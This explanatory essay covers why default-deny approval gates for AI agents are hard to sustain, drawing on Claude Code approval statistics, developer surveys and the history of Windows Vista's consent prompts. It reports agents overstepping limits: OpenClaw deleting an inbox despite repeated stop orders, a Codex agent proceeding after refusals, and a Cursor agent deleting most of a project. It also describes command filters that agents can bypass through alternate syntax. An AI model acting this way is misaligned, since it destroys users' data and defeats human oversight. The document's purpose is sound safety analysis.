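# Why blocking AI agents' actions by default is hard: override incentives, alert fatigue and rubber-stamp approval

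## What blocking by default means and what it asks of people

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages and making payments. Each action it proposes, such as one command or one payment, is a tool call. Blocking by default, or default-deny, means that no action goes ahead unless a standing rule or an approver explicitly permits it. An approver is a person, or a program standing in for one, who allows or refuses a proposed action. Under default-allow, every action goes ahead unless someone has thought to forbid it.

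Computer security has favoured default-deny for half a century, and government agencies now recommend versions of it for agents, but it is hard to keep up. Approvers stop reading the requests, and people loosen the rules until the requests no longer appear. Blocks also hold up work that should have gone ahead, and the people affected look for ways around them. Hospitals and airlines had these problems with their own warnings long before anyone supervised AI agents.

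### How a gate on tool calls works

An ordinary program sits between the model and its tools and checks each tool call against a set of rules before anything runs. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes three kinds of rules. An allow rule lets a class of actions run without a prompt. A deny rule blocks them. An ask rule brings up a permission prompt, which is a request for a person to allow or refuse one proposed action.

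When several rules fit the same call, the result depends on the order in which they are checked. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A team that denies every command for Amazon's cloud therefore can't exempt one harmless listing command with a narrower allow rule. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order as deny, allow, ask, so an allow rule beats an ask rule where Claude Code would still prompt. Users of two products with near-identical settings can therefore see quite different numbers of prompts.

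The default determines what happens to a call that no rule matches. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a few read-only commands run freely, but an unmatched command that could change something needs a person's approval. This is default-deny, because the command is blocked unless someone allows it. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the same command runs without a prompt, and Anthropic tells users to keep that mode for isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage.

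Prompts also lead people to add allow rules. A typical Claude Code prompt offers "Yes, and don't ask again", and choosing it saves an allow rule for later sessions. This is sensible for someone who runs the same test command forty times a day, but the rule can allow more than the person intended. For example, `devbox run` launches other programs, so a rule that allows everything after it also lets the agent use it to run `rm -rf`, the command for deleting whole folders.

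Rules of this kind match the text of a command, but the same action can be written in several ways. A deny rule against commands beginning `git push`, which send code to a shared server, doesn't catch `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic says such a rule is not a security boundary around the program and points users who need one to the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. Slides from the University of Texas at Austin distinguish between what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The operating system enforces the limits on what the agent can touch, even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. Users still need to check what each control covers, because Claude Code can reach their files through both its built-in file tools and the shell commands it launches, and the University of Vermont warns that a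 control on one route doesn't automatically cover the other.

A sandbox has the great advantage of needing nobody's attention, but it isn't enough on its own. An agent that tidies a mailbox must have access to it, and restricting which servers the agent can contact won't prevent it from permanently deleting messages instead of archiving them. Someone still has to decide which actions to allow within the sandbox.

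### The case for refusing by default

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at MIT, gave the idea its classic statement in 1975. They listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They traced the principle to a suggestion E. Glaser had made ten years earlier.

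They had two arguments. The first was that the designers of any large system will fail to think properly about some objects, and it is safer if access to those is blocked. The second was that mistakes are easier to notice when access is blocked by default. A flawed mechanism for granting permission tends to fail by refusing access, which people soon notice, while a flawed mechanism for listing exclusions tends to let someone in, which ordinary use may never reveal. Both arguments apply to agents, if anything more strongly. The author of a deny list has to foresee every way of writing a dangerous command, and the `git push` example suggests how hard that is.

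But people notice a wrong refusal quickly because it stops someone's work, which gives that person a reason to want a looser rule. Saltzer and Schroeder's list of principles also includes "psychological acceptability", which means the interface must be easy enough to use that people apply the protection routinely and correctly. Much of the difficulty with agents comes from trying to satisfy both this principle and fail-safe defaults. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, though later users of the phrase "fail-safe" don't always treat them that way.

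Current guidance applies the principle more narrowly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer. It would also require prior human approval for any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, because a person should review actions where a mistake would do great damage or be hard to reverse. It says that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

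*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that sending every action to a person leads to tired reviewers and rubber-stamp approval, while sending none leaves the agent's autonomy unlimited. Its baseline lets agents read without asking, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applies stricter approval to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If nobody answers in time, the usual fallback is to block the action. AWS accepts standing permissions for routine operations if each one covers a specific command or resource, but rejects wildcard grants because they remove human review from an entire class of operations. This approach seems right, but requiring a reviewer for low-risk changes still means a lot of reviewing for coding agents, whose work consists largely of such changes.

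### An instruction is not a block

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. According to Krebs on Security (2026), OpenClaw is most useful when it has access to the user's entire digital life. Yue told it "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026), but it began deleting her mail anyway.

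The screenshot she posted shows her messages from the next few minutes. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she was typing in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out everything old. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction to wait. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent software condenses the earlier part, a step called compaction. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the condensed version left out the instruction. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she called the episode a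 "rookie mistake". Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were lost, while a conference speaker whom Ahmed quotes said the whole inbox was.

Where the restriction was placed matters more than the size of the loss. "Confirm before acting" was a sentence in the model's input, with the same standing as any other sentence there, and nothing outside the model checked whether the agent had obeyed it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the computer scientist Ting Yan (2026) concludes from the case that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Anthropic makes the same distinction for its own product, Claude Code. A user's prompt shapes what Claude tries to do but does not change what Claude Code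 allows.

With an ask rule on the delete command, the program holding the rule would have stopped the first deletion and waited for an answer, no matter what had dropped out of the conversation. An email login that could read messages but not delete them would also have prevented the deletion. James Wilson, a security journalist quoted by Krebs on Security, won't run such agents without a virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from the real one), a separate network and strict firewall rules. Those are good precautions against an attacker, but they would have done little here because Yue had deliberately given the agent access to her mailbox.

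If the ask rule had been in place and the agent had proposed deleting a thousand old messages in batches of twenty, she would have faced fifty prompts in a row, most of them about newsletters. She might well have stopped reading them before the end.

### One dangerous action in 2,000

That depends partly on arithmetic, which uses three terms. A false alarm is a safe action that the gate flags or blocks. A miss is a dangerous action that gets through. The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that are dangerous.

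If an agent proposes 2,000 actions and one is dangerous, a gate that requires approval for every action produces 2,000 prompts, only one of which matters. These figures are illustrative, as real base rates vary with the task and are hard to know.

A filter can reduce the number of prompts by asking the person only about actions it flags. Suppose it flags 95% of dangerous actions and 10% of safe ones. For 2,000 actions, one of them dangerous, it would produce about 201 prompts on average (0.95 for the dangerous action and 199.9 for the safe ones). Only about 1 prompt in 211 (200.85 / 0.95) would concern a dangerous action. The person would have about a tenth as many prompts to review, but more than 99% of them would still be needless.

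In general, if *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of dangerous actions that the filter flags and *f* the share of safe actions that it flags, then

share of prompts that matter = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the result depends far more on *f* than on *d*. Raising *d* from 95% to 100% only moves the result from 1 in 211 to 1 in 201. Cutting *f*, the false alarm rate, from 10% to 0.4% moves it to about 1 in 9.

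| What causes a prompt | Prompts per 2,000 actions | Prompts that matter | Approval rate of a faultless approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 99.95% |
| Filter with 10% false alarms | about 201 | about 1 in 211 | 99.5% |
| Filter with 0.4% false alarms | about 9 | about 1 in 9 | 89% |

With *d* at 95%, filtering lets one dangerous action in twenty through without any person seeing it, which at this base rate means one in every 40,000 actions. Asking about everything puts every dangerous action in front of a person, but how many are stopped depends on how well that person reads the prompts. If someone facing 2,000 prompts catches half the dangerous actions, the protection is 50%. If filtering cuts the prompts to nine and the person catches nine-tenths of the dangerous actions shown, the protection is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%. Those two catch rates are made up,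 and the comparison could come out the other way for an unusually patient reader. A gate's protection is the share of dangerous actions it shows to a person multiplied by the share of those the person catches, so a designer who asks more questions to raise the first may lower the second.

If the gate blocked everything the filter flags without asking a person, then with 10% false alarms it would stop 200 legitimate actions to prevent one bad one. Few users would put up with such an agent for long.

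### Three ways an approval can fail

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to warnings caused by seeing many of them, most of them unnecessary. It comes partly from habituation, the weakening of a response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. The low base rate of harmful actions contributes directly. An approver may read the first ten prompts with care, but 210 harmless prompts teach them to expect the next one to be harmless too.

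Rubber-stamp approval is approval without examination. It can result from fatigue or from automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of checking it, which can affect even the first prompt of the day. Sometimes reviewers also have too little information to examine an action. AWS describes reviewers who see only the proposed action, without the reasoning, data sources or consequences, and says that this turns the review into a formality. Even a rested, conscientious person can rubber-stamp under those conditions.

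An override incentive is any burden or reward that makes it easier for a person to allow an action than to stop it. The approver may have read every word and understood the risk, but refusing means a delayed release, an annoyed colleague or a form to fill in, while allowing takes one keypress. The same incentives affect whoever writes the rules. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives an invented but recognisable example that doesn't involve a tired reviewer. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access, including the power to approve payments.

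How people act on these incentives depends on the design of the gate. An override means going ahead despite a warning or block by a route that the system provides, such as a "continue" button. A workaround uses a route that the designers did not intend, such as borrowing someone else's login. A hard stop is a block that the person facing it can't override on the spot. Replacing a warning with a hard stop removes the override but not the incentive, so people may turn to workarounds instead.

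These problems need different remedies, so a wrong diagnosis wastes effort. Fewer prompts should help a tired reviewer, but not one whose manager tracks delays. A fuller explanation in each prompt helps a reviewer who lacked context, but gives one with alert fatigue more text to skip. Changing who bears the consequences of a refusal might be the only way to reduce an override incentive, and software designers seldom control that.

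The failures are hard to tell apart from outside because they all leave a long record of approvals, as does good judgement. When the users of a coding agent approve well over nine prompts in ten, they may be careless, or most of the requests may have been fine. The last column of the table shows the size of the problem. With a prompt for every action, a faultless approver allows 99.95% of requests and a person who never reads them allows 100%, a difference of one decision in 2,000. With the better filter, the faultless approver's rate drops to 89%, even though that person is no more careful than before.

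What counts as a dangerous action is less clear than the arithmetic. Yan studies overreach, in which an agent's action goes beyond what the user asked for, but a user who sees such an action proposed may reasonably decide that they want it. Counting that approval as a failure requires knowing what the user wanted, and the log records only the answer. Better evidence comes from mixing known bad actions in with ordinary ones and counting how many the approver stops, or from timing the answers, since someone who approves a forty-line command in two seconds is unlikely to have read it carefully.

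## Permission prompts in Claude Code: what users do with them

For Claude Code, Anthropic has published both a record of what users approve and a test with a planted dangerous command. Other researchers have asked developers how they read permission prompts and have studied cases where the prompts failed.

In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user to approve most file edits, shell commands and network access, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Someone has to be there to answer, so users can't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges. Manual mode was the default until August 14, 2026. Since then, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Usage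 figures from before the change therefore describe people who got prompts unless they took steps to avoid them.

### Approved commands and rejected plans

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. It sees the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

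But the rate alone can't show that. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts. If one action in 2,000 were dangerous, someone who refused only dangerous actions would refuse 0.05%, or one-sixtieth as many. Most of the users' refusals presumably have little to do with danger and happen because the command was wrong or unnecessary, or because the user wanted the job done differently.

Anthropic makes a better argument by comparing permission prompts with plan approvals. Claude Code can also write a plan for a task and ask the user to approve it, and users reject 39% of these plans. People using the same product do read some requests and turn them down, so a habit of approving everything can't explain what goes wrong with permission prompts.

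Even if users read commands as closely as plans, they would probably reject far fewer than 39% of the commands. A plan can be unsatisfactory without being dangerous, for instance because it misreads the task or takes a clumsy route. Users lose little by rejecting it, since the work hasn't started and the next plan will probably be better. Once they have approved a plan, most of the commands that carry it out ought to be acceptable.

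In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Only 34% said they intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, shows a similar pattern. Claude Code's users cut the agent off only 3.5% to 5.2% of the time, but they corrected it after about 46% of their instructions.

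Developers seem to supervise mainly to check the agent's direction. A plan describes that direction in ordinary language, and they usually review one per task. With a permission prompt, they have to judge whether a single step is safe, often from shell syntax, and then do the same for the next step. The gap between 39% and 3% is good evidence that users treat the two requests differently, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they miss.

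### Rules that stop the prompts appearing

Users also write rules that stop the prompts from appearing. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program without asking. A Python program can delete a folder or upload a file as easily as a shell command can, so Anthropic treats such rules as practically the same as allowing everything.

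Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. On the first reading, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything. On the second, about half of them did, or roughly a quarter of all active command-line users. Either way, a large minority of users had such a rule, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

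In total, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure includes both people who switched off every check and people who got tired of approving the same test command, and the second group is hardly reckless. It is more worrying that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments, where Anthropic considers the setting acceptable, but the company gives no breakdown.

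Users have an understandable incentive to bypass permissions, because the least protected setting is also the least work. A sandbox is a safer way to avoid prompts, but Anthropic describes it as high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Bypassing permissions takes no maintenance.

Allow rules also make the approval rate harder to interpret. Approval rose from 93% to 97% between the two reports, even though allow rules might be expected to lower it. They mostly remove prompts that a user has grown tired of approving, so the remaining prompts should be less routine. Users may have become less careful, newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the fussier users may have moved to auto mode. Anthropic doesn't say, and one can't tell from a log of approvals.

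### One dangerous command each for 1,053 testers

A planted command avoids that problem. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

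The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed 6 that the testers refused.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The right-hand side of the table shows that the testers would have added little as a backstop to the automated check. Of the 116 commands that got past the check, they caught 6, or about 5%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937 and let 110 through.

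Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with alert fatigue, but fatigue accounts for only a small part of the failure, because testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session. They may have brought the habit of clicking through prompts from their ordinary work, or they may never have thought that checking commands was part of the job.

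Or the testers may not have cared, which is the main reason to doubt the figure. The code wasn't theirs, so they lost nothing by approving the deletion of files in a test environment, and refusing might well have seemed like a delay in a paid task. A developer whose own unsaved work is in the folder has much more reason to look. Low stakes don't explain the fall from 17% to 5% as well, since nothing was at stake at the start either. Still, Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the planted command. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster.

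Other features of the test probably made the testers perform better than they would in real work. People tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command in real work can look like a sensible next step.

The comparison also doesn't measure how often the automated check raises false alarms. Each tester saw one planted command, and the reported result is how many of these the testers and the check each stopped. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, even though it would be useless in practice. Anthropic measured false alarms separately, on other data.

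Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the experiment. It published the result in the article announcing that it was making auto mode the default, alongside the claim that teams using auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approval. But he notes that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks.

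The testers' 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects, where they have something to lose. The ranking is more reliable, because even if those developers caught four times as many as the testers, they would catch about 54%, still well short of 89%.

Anthropic has some evidence from real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious damage that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, so the manual sessions may have included more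 work that could break something important. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. Without knowing how often the safety systems flagged sessions in each mode, we can't tell which mode caused more harm overall.

### What developers say about their own attention

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study not tied to a product launch, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Of the 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. The researchers also found that 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, which they think is probably an underestimate.

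These are self-reports from volunteers with an interest in the subject. 47.7% say they read carefully, but only 13.6% of testers refused an obviously dangerous command. The testers were different people in a different setting, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but the volunteers may well have overrated their own attention.

The interviews better show why attention lapses, pointing to both the number of prompts and the pressure to finish work. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another complained that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver.

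Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Someone who approves the same kind of request thirty times may trust the agent, or may have stopped reading the requests around the tenth. If a system learns from past clicks which actions to allow and can't tell these cases apart, it will give standing permission to actions the user approved without paying attention.

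Refusing can also be unsatisfying. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and after a while it stopped asking and carried on. The agent may have found a legitimate alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was respecting the limits they had tried to set. Users who see refusals make so little difference have less reason to refuse.

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving agent actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance. This is a serious gap in oversight because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the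 finished code.

Developers who knew about the risks did not review agents' actions more closely either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the association remained. The finding suggests that a training course on the dangers of agents may not fix the problem, though it doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

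In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Skimming harmless requests to focus on dangerous ones is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it works only if users can tell from the prompt which requests are dangerous.

### Prompts that hide what a command does

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, and eleven other products for the rest. In 158 reports, someone suffered confirmed harm. The others describe a demonstrated attack or a weakness that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

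The researchers judged that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, a user had let actions run without individual approval, for example by switching on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything. In 31, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to decide. A few reports fall into both groups.

One of their examples is a prompt Codex showed after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt contained a line of shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement, and searched the file for the result. The script was harmless, but a person would need to know shell scripting and read it closely to be sure. The prompt also had an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a general command for editing files in place. Choosing it was an easy way to answer a confusing question, but it would let Codex edit many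 other files without asking.

Short commands can be worse, because they don't show what they will run. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues also describe an agent running `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling a program, on a project that includes a malicious package. The package's build script reads the user's SSH key, a file used to log in to other machines, and changes the user's shell settings. The user sees the same two words whether or not the package is malicious, so even an alert, careful user who approves the command is giving rubber-stamp approval.

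Some of the reports also describe users removing safeguards that got in their way. When a sandbox blocks a legitimate command, many agents offer to run it again outside the sandbox, and Zhong and colleagues find that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off altogether. One user of Cursor, another coding tool, disabled its delete protection so the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

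We can't tell from public reports how often any of this happens. People post when they lose files but seldom when a prompt prevents a loss, and nobody knows how many sessions went by without incident for the 290 that were reported. Failures in the software around the model, such as command filters that an agent could get around, were a more common cause than failures in user review, and contributed to 218 reports. The reports do show that a prompt can fail in ways that more careful reading couldn't have prevented.

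Zhong and colleagues propose letting users review an agent's changes after it makes them. They built a file system called YoloFS that keeps the changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed them. The user can see which files a command added, changed or deleted instead of having to guess what it will do. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS still asks before the agent opens a sensitive file. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes before they reached the real files.

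That last step depends on someone reading the final list, so inattention is still a problem. People may do better with this kind of material, though. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line listings of what changed) less often approved destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. These developers may just be more careful people, but careful code review in general showed no such link. A list of changed files doesn't help with emails or payments, which can't be held back once the agent has sent them.

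### Do supervisors get worse or change their methods?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that better tools won't be enough, because supervising agents wears down the abilities people need to supervise them.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle, which tend to be the hardest. Likewise, someone who lets an agent write all the code and run all the commands gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot a bad command. A new programmer who starts out with agents may never acquire it.

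They add that the damage could feed back into the agents. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents by signals such as how often users disapprove. A tired approver tends to accept any explanation that reads smoothly. If those approvals count as success, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, even if no one intends it, which will make careful review even less likely.

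The argument is plausible, but this position paper draws on other people's studies, and much of the evidence is indirect. For example, it cites a finding that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity, which is little evidence about whether a programmer who has used Claude Code for a year has become worse at spotting a dangerous deletion. Mitchell and colleagues also present the feedback loop only as a possibility and don't show it operating in a deployed agent.

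They also respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did with search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, they argue, while an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a long plan that is already under way. This difference makes adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people fail to adapt.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. This suggests that experience didn't simply make users passive. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping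 in when something goes wrong. It argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The rise in interruptions may have more mundane explanations. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing the next prompt, but users who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt it, so switching modes would by itself produce some increase. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input. The comparison is also partly between different people. The study covered accounts opened after September 19, 2025 and appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day and been a very heavy user from the start. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on the technology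 news site The Decoder, says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Why users interrupt the agent matters more than how often they do it. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). This matches surveys in which developers describe supervising agents to direct their work. It shows that experienced users still pay attention to the work, but not that they notice dangerous commands in time. Their attention counts against the most pessimistic version of the argument by Mitchell and colleagues.

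Interrupting works well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but not when a single command wipes a folder before anyone can react. An agent can also delete a lot while its user is telling it to stop, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox. When Anthropic used Claude to classify tool calls made through its public interface for developers, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. So watching and interrupting may be a good way to supervise most of what an agent does, yet fail on the small share of actions that most need a check beforehand.

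Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who give agents more freedom make up for it in other ways, and found none. Those developers more often approved actions without close review and were no more likely to use other safeguards. The survey didn't measure whether they interrupted agents more often, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's account, but it gives some reason to doubt that they compensate for the extra freedom.

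The agent can also stop to ask for clarification, which would leave the user with less to do. Anthropic reports that Claude Code does this more often than people interrupt it, especially on complex tasks, but *SWE-chat* reports that the agent asked for clarification 3.0% to 3.2% of the time, slightly less often than users interrupted it. The two studies cover different users and may count pauses differently. It would be unwise to rely on the agent's questions until someone explains the discrepancy.

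Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an organisation could plant known errors in an agent's output and check whether the people supervising it catch them, then give those people a break, a change of task or retraining when they start to miss too many. Repeating the test on new and experienced users, in projects they care about, would also help settle the disagreement by showing whether experience makes them better or worse at catching what matters. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the scores to judge people's performance.

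## Windows Vista's consent prompts and browser warnings

Consumer software has used such prompts for much longer than coding agents have. Windows Vista, which Microsoft released in 2007, blocked any system-level change until the user agreed to it, and web browsers have long shown warnings before opening pages that look dangerous. Microsoft and the browser makers counted what users did and then changed the design.

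### Administrator rights in Vista

Microsoft called the Vista feature User Account Control (UAC). An administrator account on Windows can change anything on the machine, while a standard account can't change system settings. About 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights, so any program the owner ran, including a virus, could turn off the firewall.

Ben Fathi's *User Account Control* (2008), a post on Microsoft's "Engineering Windows 7" blog, explains how Vista limited what programs could do without consent. When the owner logged in, Vista issued two security tokens, which are records of what an account may do. Programs normally ran with the token that carried standard rights. If a program needed administrator rights, Vista asked the owner for consent on a "secure desktop", where malicious software couldn't imitate the prompt. Someone on a standard account had to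 enter an administrator's password instead, so a parent could decide what a child installed. A company could remove the choice and show its employees only a refusal.

Vista denied only system-level changes by default, but the prompts were still common. In Vista's first months, 50% of sessions included at least one prompt, where a session lasted from logon to logoff, up to 24 hours. One user complained about having to confirm "what I just told the computer to do". Downloads were especially tiresome because Internet Explorer often showed its own security warning just before the UAC prompt.

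People using administrator accounts at home approved 89% of the prompts, and 91% after Service Pack 1, Vista's first major update. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit but, as with agent prompts, the approval rate alone can't show whether they were. Better evidence comes from a laboratory study in which only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. Participants who couldn't say what a prompt was about probably didn't think much about their answer.

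### Making programs need fewer rights

UAC was also meant to change how companies wrote software. Microsoft's later article of the same title, *User Account Control*, explains that because most users were administrators, developers had come to rely on administrator rights, often unintentionally. Their programs then failed for anyone with a standard account. Under UAC, a program that needed administrator rights at startup would annoy customers every time they opened it, until its developer removed the need for those rights. Microsoft's *The Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 Developer Story* (2006) gave developers some notice by setting out the requirements before Vista went on sale.

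It seems to have worked. Fathi reports that the number of different programs and tasks causing prompts fell 78%, from 775,312 in the early months to 168,149 in August 2008. The real improvement may have been smaller because, as Fathi points out, people install more software and change more settings when a machine is new. He also doesn't say whether the two counts cover equally long periods, and a longer period would include more of the programs that people rarely use.

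Users noticed a smaller change, since the share of sessions with a prompt fell only from 50% to 33%. This was partly because Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts. With Service Pack 1, the number of Windows components among the 50 most frequent causes rose from 17 to 29, as other companies reduced their prompts.

UAC was probably better at getting developers to change their software than at getting users to make careful decisions. The prompts put pressure on developers because they irritated users, whether or not anyone read them. The benefit also lasts, because a program without administrator rights can do less damage even when its user clicks carelessly. But users couldn't fix the programs that triggered the prompts, and some experienced users turned UAC off.

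### What Windows 7 changed

For Windows 7, Microsoft revised the wording of the prompts and tried to reduce their number. In its own tests of new designs, 83% of participants could say why they were seeing the prompt, up from 13%. A company executive promised "a lot fewer" prompts, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* lists additional tasks that people could do without an administrator's approval, and a Control Panel setting that let administrators choose how often Windows prompted them.

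The default setting also no longer required administrators to confirm their own changes to Windows settings. To make this possible, Windows 7 automatically gave some of its own programs administrator rights, which was in effect an allow rule for Microsoft's software. But a malicious program already running in the user's account could try to act through one of those trusted programs and gain administrator rights without a prompt.

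The promised 29% therefore combines two kinds of change. Rewriting a program so that it no longer needs administrator rights removes the danger along with the prompt, but when Windows grants the rights silently, only the prompt goes away. The exemption also eased the pressure on Microsoft to fix its own components, while other companies' programs still caused prompts.

### Which browser warnings people heed

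Vista prompted for every administrative action, whether or not it was dangerous. A browser warns only when it detects some evidence of a problem, so a larger share of its warnings should point to real problems. Many security experts still expected people to ignore them, and Edward Felten and Gary McGraw had joked that users would pick dancing pigs over security every time.

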